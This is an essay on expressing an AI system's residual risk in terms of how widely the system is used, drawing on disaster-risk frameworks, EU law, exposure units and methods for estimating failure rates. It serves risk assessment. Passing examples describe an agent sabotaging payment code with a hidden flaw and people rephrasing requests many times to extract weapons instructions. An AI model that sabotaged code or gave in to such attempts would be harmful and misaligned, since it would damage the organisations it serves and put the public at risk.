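# Stating an AI system's remaining risk as a function of how widely it is used

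## What residual risk and exposure mean for AI

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer or operator has applied safeguards to a system. For an AI system, it depends on how often the system fails and how much people use it, so it can rise even when the failure rate falls. In an invented example, a medical assistant gives dangerously wrong advice in 2 of every million conversations, and people hold 10 million conversations with it a month, so the expected number of failures is 20 a month. The developer then halves the failure rate to 1 in a million, but use grows fivefold to 50 million conversations a month. The expected number of failures rises to 50 a month, 2.5 times what it was.

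A developer could report only the halved rate, and a critic only the 50 failures, without saying anything false. Describing both in one statement requires terms from general risk management and from research on earthquakes and floods.

### Residual risk and total risk

*Framing Risk* (2023), the opening part of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The framework defines residual risk as the risk remaining after risk treatment, a definition borrowed from ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk management. Elsewhere it defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". A filter that stops nine attacks in ten has mitigated a risk, so the second definition, read literally, might not count the attacks that still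 get through. The first definition is better to work with because it does count them. The framework also calls for providers to document residual risks for the organisations that acquire a system and for its end users. NIST is now revising the framework, so the wording may change.

The EU AI Act makes residual risk a legal test for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 9(5), the provider's measures must leave a residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The word "overall" suggests that providers should add up the risks from different hazards, such as wrong advice, leaked data and discriminatory output, but it is much less clear that they should also add up risk across uses. Article 9(5) does not specify a level of use for this judgement, so a provider could pass the test at launch and then see use of its system grow a hundredfold.

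In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that robots that keep learning after deployment cannot be fully aligned with human values, so some harmful incidents will keep happening. They consider the residual risk acceptable when it is limited and justified, and when its assessment stays open to modification. They compare the robot to a playground, where children will fall, so the builder keeps the drops low and the ground soft. The comparison can be extended to scale, since a builder who judged a playground safe enough for thirty children has reason to reassess it when three hundred turn up.

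The quantity that rose in the medical example is total risk, which means the expected harm, or the probability of at least one serious event, over all use in a stated period. Expected harm suits frequent and fairly small losses. The probability of at least one event suits harms so grave that a single occurrence is too many. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, adopts the expected-harm version. It defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a specified time horizon. In symbols, with p(ω) for the probability of an outcome ω and h(ω) for its harm:

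Risk = Σ p(ω) × h(ω), summed over all outcomes ω

Under this definition, a model's risk can change when deployment conditions change, even if the model stays the same.

Older definitions of risk can account for how widely a system is used, but they don't require it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) draws on the engineers Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. But a likelihood needs a denominator. One in a million per conversation is a very different risk from one in a million per year, yet both fit "probability combined with severity", the formula common to most standards.

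### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) takes its definitions of these terms from the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction. Hazard is the source of potential harm, exposure is the people and resources that could be harmed, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to the hazard's effects. In an earthquake zone, the hazard is the earthquake, with its probability and magnitude. Exposure is the people and buildings in the zone, and vulnerability depends on building standards, response plans and temporary shelters. The division is useful because each component has its own remedy. Governments cannot prevent an earthquake, but they can reduce exposure by limiting construction near the fault and reduce vulnerability by requiring stronger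 buildings.

Reducing one component can also increase another. A levee makes floods rarer, so people build on the land behind it, and a flood that does come over the top destroys more.

Disaster research often summarizes this as Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. The equation is usually conceptual rather than arithmetic. *Multi-Hazard Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Damage Prediction* (2025), a paper on forecasting disaster losses, says it mainly illustrates how risk emerges from the interplay of the three components. The factors can be multiplied literally once each has a unit, as in CLIMADA, a model of losses from natural catastrophes whose formula the same paper gives. CLIMADA calculates risk as the probability of an event times the damage. The damage is a sum over sites, and each site contributes the value of its assets multiplied by a function of the hazard there. That function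 represents vulnerability by converting, for example, a depth of water into a share of value lost.

For the invented medical assistant, suppose the hazard is 1 failure per million conversations, the exposure is 50 million conversations a month, and the vulnerability is €200 of harm per failure. When these are multiplied, conversations and failures cancel, leaving €10,000 of expected harm a month, up from €4,000 before the improvement and the growth.

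Even with units, multiplying averages can give a badly wrong total, which is why CLIMADA adds up risk site by site. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 45 million of the conversations involve healthy adults, with 0.5 failures per million and €100 of harm per failure. The other 5 million involve seriously ill people, with 5.5 failures per million and €1,100 of harm per failure. Averaged over conversations, the failure rate is still 1 per million and the harm per failure is still €200, which gives a total of €10,000. Calculated separately, the two groups contribute €2,250 and €30,250, for a total of €32,500. The total from averages is too low because failures are more frequent among the people they harm most.

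### How the three-part analysis came to AI

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the disaster equation in its guidance for researchers who study existential risks, meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The paper calls the equation "notional" and notes that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". In its example, the operator of a chemical plant can switch to less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build far from towns (exposure) or give workers protective clothing (vulnerability). The paper then matches areas of AI safety research to the components. Alignment research makes a model's hazards rarer and milder, robustness research lowers vulnerability, and monitoring lowers exposure. Work on the surrounding institutions affects all three.

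Another version of the equation divides the product by "ability to cope". If people lost control of a very capable AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and the risk would then be limitless. This is a fair reminder that some losses allow no recovery, but it requires dividing by zero, which confirms that the equation was never meant for calculation.

The same guide measures reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds 99.99% of the time has four nines, and each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat an extra nine as a tenfold reduction in the chance of catastrophe. If the nines measure reliability per use, this holds only while usage stays constant, because ten times the use would cancel the gain.

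Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) give a fuller philosophical treatment in *AI-Related Risk*. The AI Act ties levels of regulation to levels of risk, but they argue that no general framework exists for thinking about AI-related risk. They propose using the disaster researchers' three components (hazard, exposure and vulnerability) to understand where a risk comes from and to choose where to intervene. Their companion chapter on uncertainty gives examples. Software that manages road traffic is risky because of its hazard, since a malfunction can kill even when few people are on the road. Robots for elderly care or for classrooms may fail rarely and reach few people, but they still call for caution because those people are vulnerable.

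Recommender systems, the programs that choose what users of a social network see, are risky because so many people are exposed to them. One bad recommendation does little, but small effects on privacy, habits and opinion add up across a large platform's users. EU law defines a "very large" platform as one with more than 45 million users a month in the Union. *AI-Related Risk*, a 2026 lecture by Schiaffonati, Chiffi and Zanotti, calls such systems "exposure-critical". It points out that the AI Act's draft list of high-risk systems did not include recommender systems until the amendments of June 2023, and that exposure helps explain the proposed addition.

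This analysis is the closest precedent for treating scale itself as a source of risk. Its argument is persuasive, but it sorts systems without measuring them. Its only unit for "high exposure" is a legal threshold for platforms, so it gives a reason to scrutinize a recommender but no way to rank it against a traffic controller. A developer also cannot use it to check whether last year's safety improvement kept pace with growth.

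Zanotti and colleagues themselves doubt that measurement is always possible. They find all three components hard to estimate for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can use for many tasks, including some that nobody planned. For example, anyone can foresee that someone will trick a code-writing model into producing malware, but it is unclear how to estimate the probability of that before large-scale deployment. It is also hard to say whom a failure would affect, because the number of users and the variety of their uses keep growing.

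Legal risk assessment has the same difficulty. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, recommend asking "what if" across a range of deployment scenarios, and observe that the most far-reaching general-purpose systems need a wider set of scenarios than high-risk systems do. As a system spreads, it can be used in new ways as well as more often.

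This objection is strong against anyone who claims to know the total in advance, but weaker against a conditional estimate. A developer who cannot predict how many conversations people will hold next year can still work out the expected number of failures if they hold 50 million a month, and can count the conversations afterwards. However, the estimate will not include failures that nobody thought to define.

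People may also become more vulnerable to an AI system's errors as they come to rely on it. The 2026 lecture gives the hypothetical example of an insulin pump that relies on an AI glucose monitor fitted to one patient's body. If the patient develops a new illness that changes how their glucose behaves, the monitor's readings go wrong and so do the doses. A patient who has come to trust the device and stopped checking it is more vulnerable to the error than a new user would be. This mechanism is plausible, and if reliance grows along with use, a calculation that holds vulnerability fixed will understate the total risk.

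### Where different authors put exposure

A recent survey of expert opinion on AI risks counts this kind of reliance as part of exposure. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Among other things, the experts rated how vulnerable seven groups of actors and 14 economic sectors are to 24 risks. The survey defines an actor's vulnerability as its exposure and its sensitivity. Exposure covers both how much an actor deals with AI systems, through its staff, activities or property, and how much it depends on them. Sensitivity is how much harm the actor would suffer if the hazard occurred.

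On a five-point scale, AI users and affected members of the public received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly received 2. Sectors that use less AI, such as food services and agriculture, scored lower than finance or national security.

These results summarize expert belief, and the sector result shows a drawback of the definition. If farms adopted AI widely, their vulnerability rating could rise because they used more of it, even if no farm became worse at coping with a failure. This may not matter for ranking sectors, but it matters a good deal for tracking one system as its use grows, because a single rating cannot show whether use or fragility has changed.

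Dependence on AI has been classified in at least three ways. Hendrycks and Mazeika, for example, list "enfeeblement", the loss of know-how as people delegate more to machines, as a hazard.

| Source | What exposure covers | Where dependence goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | How far people, property and systems are subject to hazards; monitoring reduces it | Hazard |
| Schiaffonati and colleagues | People and assets that could come to harm | Vulnerability |
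| Saeri and colleagues | Interaction with AI and dependence on it | Exposure, itself a part of vulnerability |
| Usage from here on | People, activities and assets within the hazard's reach, measured by how much and where people use the system | Vulnerability |

None of these placements is wrong, but a calculation has to use one. From here on, a hazard is a potentially harmful event, which for AI means a failure or misuse of the system. Its frequency is the failure rate, the probability of a defined failure in one unit of use. Exposure has the meaning given in the table's last row. One way to measure it is reach, the number of people who directly interact with a model. The term "reach" also has its own role in EU law. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard harms those exposed to it. It includes dependence, which is how poorly people or organisations manage when the system fails or disappears.

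Separating use from dependence is practical because a developer can count conversations in its logs and limit them, but a count of conversations does not measure dependence. Users are mostly the ones who can reduce dependence, for example by keeping backup procedures and staff who still know how to do the work. Monitoring is also classified differently here. A monitor that catches a dangerous answer before anyone reads it does not change the number of conversations, so it counts as a safeguard that lowers the failure rate.

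### The proposal

The proposal is that a statement of residual risk should include how the total changes with use and what scale of use is assumed. Safety engineers already accept something close to the second requirement. They write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition from that tradition, under which such an argument holds "for a given application in a given operating environment". Fifty million conversations a month is part of an AI system's operating environment, much as the number of flights is for an aircraft engine.

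The statement for the invented assistant might be that it gives one dangerous answer per million conversations. That is about 50 a month at the present 50 million monthly conversations, and about 100 if use doubles and the failure rate stays the same. The constant failure rate is the assumption most open to doubt, because doubling use brings in new people with new questions, and the tests behind the rate may not have covered them.

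## Choosing what to count as exposure

The statement for the hypothetical medical assistant measured exposure in conversations. Its developer could also have counted users or messages, and the developer of a system that carries out tasks by itself could count actions or hours. These quantities can grow at very different rates, so a projection of total risk based on the wrong one can be several times too high or too low.

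### Seven candidate units

At least seven units of exposure are plausible. Two apply to agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks with many steps.

| Unit | Harms it fits | What it leaves out | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered users | Leaks of stored account data | Whether anyone still uses the account | The company that runs the app |
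| Weekly users | Gradual effects on beliefs and habits | How much each person uses the system, and for what | The company that runs the app |
| Conversations | Bad advice on one problem | How long each conversation lasts | The company that runs the app |
| Messages | Errors that any single answer can contain, such as an invented citation | Which messages belong to the same problem | The company that runs the app; the model's provider sees requests |
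| Agent actions | Deleted files, wrong payments, sabotage | How much damage each action could do | The agent's operator, and in part the model's provider |
| Hours of unsupervised operation | Mistakes that get worse until somebody notices | How much the agent does in an hour | The agent's operator |
| Organisations or critical systems served | Failures of hospitals, banks or power grids | The size of each organisation and its dependence on the system | Customers, resellers and some sector regulators |

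The number of registered users is usually a poor measure of exposure because it includes people who signed up once and never came back. It is the right measure for a leak of stored conversations, though, because conversations in abandoned accounts can leak as easily as those in active ones.

Choosing between conversations and messages is harder. Someone with chest pain might send an assistant ten messages, and if it misreads the first, all ten answers may be wrong. Counting messages would then give ten failures, though only one patient was in danger. Counting conversations gives one failure, but it weights a two-message exchange the same as a two-hundred-message exchange, which has many more chances for error.

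An agent's actions differ greatly in what they can damage. An agent that reads 1,000 files and deletes one has performed 1,001 actions, but only the deletion could lose data. An operator can correct for this by counting only the actions that change something. Counting hours of unsupervised operation reflects how long a mistake can continue before anyone notices, but faster agents do more in each hour. If a new agent does in one hour what an older one did in ten, its failure rate per hour can rise even though it makes fewer mistakes per task.

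The best unit of exposure for a harm is often one the developer cannot observe. A model's provider can log every request from an agent without knowing whether a person is watching the agent work, or whether the customer using it is a hospital. For models that anyone can download and run, the developer may have no usage data.

### Risk per message and risk per user

The same system can become safer when risk is measured per one unit of exposure and more dangerous when it is measured per another. The following monthly figures, all invented, describe a general-purpose chatbot in two successive years. A failure here is a dangerously wrong medical answer.

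| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 12 million |
| Conversations | 50 million | 60 million |
| Messages | 200 million | 720 million |
| Failures | 400 | 720 |
| Failures per million messages | 2 | 1 |
| Failures per million conversations | 8 | 12 |
| Failures per million users | 40 | 60 |

The risk per message halved while the risk per user rose by half. This happened because people sent three times as many messages each, 60 a month instead of 20:

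Failures per user = failures per message × messages per user

The failure rate per message halved but messages per user tripled, so the risk per user rose to 1.5 times its earlier level. Total risk rose to 1.8 times its earlier level because there were also 20% more users.

Failures per message is the better measure of whether the developer improved the model, while failures per user better reflects the danger a typical person faced in a month. But someone who sends three times as many messages presumably gets more benefit from them too. Road safety is similarly measured in both deaths per vehicle mile and deaths per person.

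The choice of unit does not affect the total for a past month. One failure per million messages over 720 million messages gives 720 failures, and so does 60 per million users over 12 million users. The choice matters when someone projects the total forward, and the easiest mistake is to combine a rate in one unit with growth in another. At the end of year 1, a developer with 400 failures a month might expect its new model to halve the failure rate per message and its number of users to grow by 20%. It would then project 400 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 240 failures a month, a third of the 720 that actually occur. The developer needed to use the growth in messages instead, because the rate it halved was per message.

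### Reach in EU law

EU law already treats the spread of a model as a source of risk. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as evaluating the models and reporting serious incidents. Under Recital 110, systemic risks "should be understood to increase with model capabilities and model reach". Recital 111 goes somewhat further by treating either high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to reach as grounds for considering a model a systemic risk.

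Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not themselves impose duties. Annex XIII lists the criteria that the European Commission must take into account when it designates a model. Five are technical, including the amount of computation used in training and the model's results on benchmarks, and two are counts of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered businesses established in the Union. The Annex sets no threshold for registered end-users.

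The number of registered accounts is a crude measure of exposure, because a business that opened an account and never sent a request counts as much as one that runs its whole call centre on the model.

The main revision of the Act so far, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, left these criteria unchanged. It entered into force in July 2026 and amended many other provisions, but not Annex XIII or the articles on systemic-risk models. The Commission can still update the Annex by delegated act, which is faster than passing new legislation. The regulation does give scale a new role in supervision. It makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and its recitals justify this partly by the platforms' reach.

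For agents, the European Commission's guidance gives more weight to what a model can do than to how many people use it. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in designating it as a systemic risk under the Annex's criterion on capabilities. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, but a regulator that looked only at the two user counts would still be applying the Annex too narrowly.

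### The Joint Research Centre study

The Act does not define reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of reach and a way to measure it. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but does not represent the Commission's position.

The paper counts only people who interact with a model directly, by giving it input that it responds to. Someone who types a question into a chatbot or uploads a document for analysis is counted, but someone who reads an AI-written article or has their mail sorted by a spam filter is not. The paper excludes indirect contact because otherwise nearly every internet user would be counted for every major model, and the number would be useless to a regulator.

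That is a good reason for a legal threshold, but it makes reach narrower than exposure. If a journalist copies a false claim from a chatbot into a newspaper, the reach is one person, but everyone who reads the article is exposed.

#### Metrics for apps and for programmatic access

For apps and websites, Röttger and colleagues would count the registered users who send more than a set number of requests to a specific model within a set period, such as a month. If an app doesn't require registration, they would count internet addresses instead, which is a little less accurate because one person may use several. They don't specify the minimum number of requests, but think it should be more than one, to exclude people who tried the model once, and low enough to include casual users.

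Programmatic access, in which a customer's software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), is harder to measure. Röttger and colleagues again propose counting users who exceed a minimum number of requests, but one API user may be a company with a large audience of its own. If an airline builds a booking assistant on somebody else's model and a million passengers use it, the company selling the API access would count one user. Röttger and colleagues would therefore require every organisation that offers a model to users to report its own count, so the airline would report its million passengers. They expect the double counting of some people to have a negligible effect on the total.

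They reject the number of API calls as a metric because a single user can make many calls. That reasoning is correct for counting people, but calls are often closer to what an analyst needs for estimating failures, since each call is another chance for the model to fail.

The study also rejects measuring use without data from providers. Downloads, web searches and news coverage reflect a model's popularity but don't show how many people use it in a given month. Surveys are little better, because most people do not know which version of a model they are using. The study concludes that only providers can supply accurate figures, but leaves open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand them.

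#### Proposed thresholds

The proposal has two thresholds. A provider would have to report monthly figures once its general-purpose models together had more than a certain number of users. The authors expect a plausible level to be in the thousands, which they think would cover hundreds of providers. The enforcement authority would then add up the reports for each model and compare the sum with a higher "trigger" threshold, above which reach would count as a factor in the model's systemic risk. They suggest setting this second threshold in the millions of users.

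Neither threshold is exact, because public information on how many people use each model is scarce, especially for the EU alone. The authors suggest collecting reports for several months before fixing the levels. They expect a few models to have many millions of users each and many more to have few.

Counting by model also creates a problem that the study does not resolve. When a developer replaces the model behind a popular app, the new model's user count starts at zero, even though the same people are asking the same questions. Monthly reports would soon show how widely the new model is used, but someone tracking total risk over several years would do better to count by app or add up the figures for successive models.

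### Where a headcount works and where it fails

Röttger and colleagues chose a headcount with harms in mind where small effects on individual users could add up, as with recommender systems. For example, a chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it could shift public debate. They give similar examples of gender stereotypes in creative writing, a tilt towards American cultural norms, and misleading answers about climate change. None of these harms requires an advanced model or a malicious user.

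A headcount suits this harm because each person has only one vote and one set of opinions, so the number of users limits the harm however many messages they send. If a biased model has 100 million users and changes the vote of one in every thousand, it changes 100,000 votes. If 1,000 enthusiasts sent as many messages as those 100 million users, the model could change at most 1,000 votes.

This count is still an imperfect measure of exposure. Someone who uses the model only to fix software will rarely encounter its political slant, but the study counts that person the same as someone who asks the model about every election, because it assumes that regulators cannot know what users discuss. A provider with suitable privacy protections could measure exposure more accurately by counting only the people who ask about contested subjects.

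Sabotage by an AI system needs a different unit of exposure. Suppose a company lets an agent edit the code of its payment software, and 50 engineers work with the agent, so its reach is 50. If the agent inserted a hidden flaw, the damage would depend on how many changes it made without adequate review and on what the software controlled, and hardly at all on whether the company had 50 engineers or 500. The unit should therefore be unreviewed changes, or hours of unsupervised operation if nobody logs the changes.

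For weapons misuse, the natural unit is the attempt, meaning one person's or group's sustained effort to get help, however many messages it takes. The number of users is a poor guide because people who want to build a weapon are not a fixed share of a chatbot's users and may seek out whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Counting messages can be falsely reassuring, because each person may rephrase a request hundreds of times and one capable person may be enough to cause the harm. For example, if 20 people each send 500 such messages and one of them obtains dangerous instructions, the success rate is 1 in 10,000 per message but 1 in 20 per attempt.

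Attempts are hard to count. A developer sees only the attempts its monitoring detects, and none by people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Röttger and colleagues exclude this private use because it would barely affect a count in the millions. That is sensible for bias, but a single private user could account for all the harm from weapons misuse.

The study also leaves out models used in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance. It acknowledges that such a model could pose a systemic risk, but treats deployment context as another way to define reach, outside its scope. A model with 30 customers would have almost no reach under the study's definition, even if all 30 ran power grids.

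This bears on their claim that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". They argue that advanced capabilities might cause catastrophes, though experts disagree on the probability, while harms from reach are probably less severe but almost certainly happening already. The claim is plausible for biased chatbots, but it is not a good reason to leave the amount of use out of an estimate of catastrophic risk. They reached it after setting aside dangerous capabilities and critical settings, the conditions under which more use could bring more opportunities for catastrophe. Recital 110 names capability and reach together.

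### What published usage figures leave out

The largest AI companies mostly publish user counts. OpenAI reported about 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT in late September 2026, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The two figures are not directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one in four weekly counts. ChatGPT's lead is therefore probably larger than the difference between the two figures.

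These figures also don't show how much each person uses the product. Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) gives a rare pair of numbers from August 2025, when ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users and people were sending it more than 3 billion messages a day. That is about 30 messages per user per week. If the same ratio held for 1.2 billion users, they would send about 36 billion messages a week, and a hypothetical failure rate of one per million messages would mean about 36,000 failures a week.

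But there is little reason to expect the ratio to stay constant. Google (2025) reported that queries to the Gemini app tripled between the second and third quarters of 2025. On its *Q4 earnings call*, the company described "significantly higher engagement per user" but gave no number. If ChatGPT's users have doubled their messages since August 2025, the invented estimate rises to 72,000 failures a week even if the number of users hasn't changed.

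Counting app users leaves out the use of products that other companies build on the same models. Google measures that traffic in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. Its API customers used 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, about 22 billion by July 2026 according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and nearly 32 billion by October according to Rijo. API traffic grew more than fourfold over roughly a year, while the number of app users grew by about half.

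Token counts are an imprecise measure of opportunities for harm, since one summary of a long document can use as many tokens as hundreds of short questions. The figure also does not show how many people used the products that generated the traffic. Even so, an estimate based only on the app's number of users would miss most of this growth.

An overall headcount can be even more misleading for agents. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had more than 1 billion active users. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* explains that this figure combines ChatGPT with Codex, a programming agent, and ChatGPT Work, which can operate other applications. Panto (2026), a software vendor's blog, cites OpenAI as saying that the two agent products had about 10 million weekly users in July, which would be about 1% of the total. Panto also reports that agent use had grown roughly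 seven- to eightfold since February. OpenAI's overall count rose only from 900 million to 1 billion in that period. The blog is weak evidence, but even if agent use grew half as much as it reports, the overall headcount would badly understate the growth in opportunities for an agent to delete a file or break a system.

Figures for organisations are scarcer and less informative. 문 (2026) reports in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* that OpenAI also announced more than 2 million business customers in July. If one in 200 of them were established in the EU, that would make 10,000, the number in Annex XIII, though the Annex counts customers of a single model. The total doesn't show how many are hospitals or banks and how many are two-person shops.

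### A rule for choosing the unit

The simplest workable rule is to count the opportunities for each harm separately. An opportunity is whatever gives the harm one chance to occur. For dangerous medical advice, it is a conversation about a medical problem. For political bias, it is a person who consults the model on political subjects, and for a weapon, it is an attempt to get the model's help.

A unit of exposure is a good one if doubling the count, with everything else unchanged, would roughly double the expected harm. Messages are a poor unit for political bias, because twice as many messages to the same people would probably not change twice as many votes.

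The rule often leads to a narrower count than the one a company publishes. In year 2 of the invented chatbot, suppose that 2% of the 720 million messages concern medicine. The 720 failures then amount to 50 per million medical messages instead of one per million messages overall. The higher rate looks worse, but it describes the same harm and gives a better projection. If new programmers double the total number of messages while medical use stays flat, the overall rate gives a projection of 1,440 failures a month, while the medical rate gives 720, which is more likely to be right.

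A developer that cannot count the opportunities directly has to count something else, such as all conversations instead of medical ones. This substitute is adequate while the medical share stays constant, so the developer should check that share from time to time, perhaps by classifying a random sample. It should also choose the unit before it calculates the rate. Depending on the unit, it could report the year 2 figures as either a 50% improvement or a 50% deterioration, and if it chose afterwards it would be tempted to report the improvement.

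Separate counts make it harder to produce one overall figure, because failures per medical conversation cannot be added to successes per weapons attempt. A developer that wants a single total has to convert each result into the same measure of harm, such as expected deaths or financial loss. It should still report the separate results, because a large fall in a frequent, minor harm could otherwise hide a small rise in a catastrophic one in the total.

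## Estimating the failure rate from tests and usage records

The invented medical assistant gave one dangerous answer per million conversations. A real developer would have to estimate that rate from tests before release or from records of use afterwards. Both are difficult when failures are rare, because a test set or a sample of records may well contain none.

### When tests find no failures

A run of clean tests does not show that the failure rate is zero, but it does make high rates implausible. If a system fails with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent, the probability that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

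(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without heart monitors. After 100 patients with no cardiac arrests, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

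If an AI system completes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.0003. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. A single failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.00047.

The bound is a poor best guess because the true rate may be far lower than 0.0003. The 300,000 failures are only a number that the tests cannot rule out. A developer with good reason to expect a low rate, such as long records from a similar model, can defend a lower estimate, but that estimate then depends mostly on that reason and only a little on the 10,000 tests.

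### What the rule of three assumes

The calculation treats the tests as a random sample of real use, but tests written by hand rarely are. Deliberately hostile prompts can make the estimated failure rate too high, and textbook questions can make it too low. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that even innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

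A better statistical method does not make an unrepresentative sample representative. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations. The method keeps the prompts that gave the worst results, generates more like them, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, the remaining prompts represent 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, of the original distribution. But that distribution is artificial, and the estimates varied substantially when the researchers changed it. They state that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

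Tests are not independent when they resemble one another. Suppose 10,000 tests consist of 100 questions in 100 wordings each. If the wording makes little difference to a particular failure, the developer has closer to 100 independent tests, and the bound on the failure rate is closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

The rule of three also requires a detector that catches every failure. If the detector catches only a share r of them, the bound becomes 3/(r × n), so missing half the failures doubles the bound. If r is zero, clean tests give no bound. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a case close to this, involving an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none of 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Applying the rule to the check's output would have given an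 upper bound of 3% on the share of defective conversations.

The main cause was that the pass-or-fail check ignored the grades a language model had given the conversations. The check reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. In a set of 220 conversations, the model wrote notes about suspected bugs on 125. A developer can find such faults by planting known failures among the tests and counting how many the detector catches.

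### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The rule of three uses only whether each test passed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by measuring how close it came to failing. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one attempt and dangerous instructions on another. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Testing each query only once can miss many that sometimes produce harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tested the open model Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000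 answers per request with the usual randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one.

#### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- **Aggregate risk** is the probability that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. In symbols, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

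In a hypothetical deployment of four queries, the probabilities of eliciting the behaviour are 0.001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2. The worst-query risk is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the behaviour frequency is one in four. The aggregate risk is about 0.21, and nearly all of it comes from the worst query. In a large deployment, however, small probabilities accumulate, so the aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is likely to elicit the behaviour.

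#### The extrapolation

All three forecasts depend on the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test set probably lacks the worst of them. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws tends towards one of three distributions. They assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, which has a convenient property. If S is the share of queries that score above a given level, the logarithm of S falls roughly in a straight line as the level rises. The method runs as follows:

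1. Draw m test queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate S for each. With 1,000 tests, S is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
4. Fit the line ln S = aψ + b to these ten points.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set S = 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
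6. Convert the score back into a probability: p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

In an invented example with 1,000 tests, the fitted line gives a score of −2.0 at 1 in 100 and −1.5 at 1 in 1,000, so each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score. A score of −1.5 corresponds to an elicitation probability of about 1%, so even the worst test query would usually get a safe answer. At 1 in 100,000 the line reaches −0.5, or about 19%, so the developer would expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that gets an unsafe answer about once in every five attempts.

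#### Accuracy in 2025

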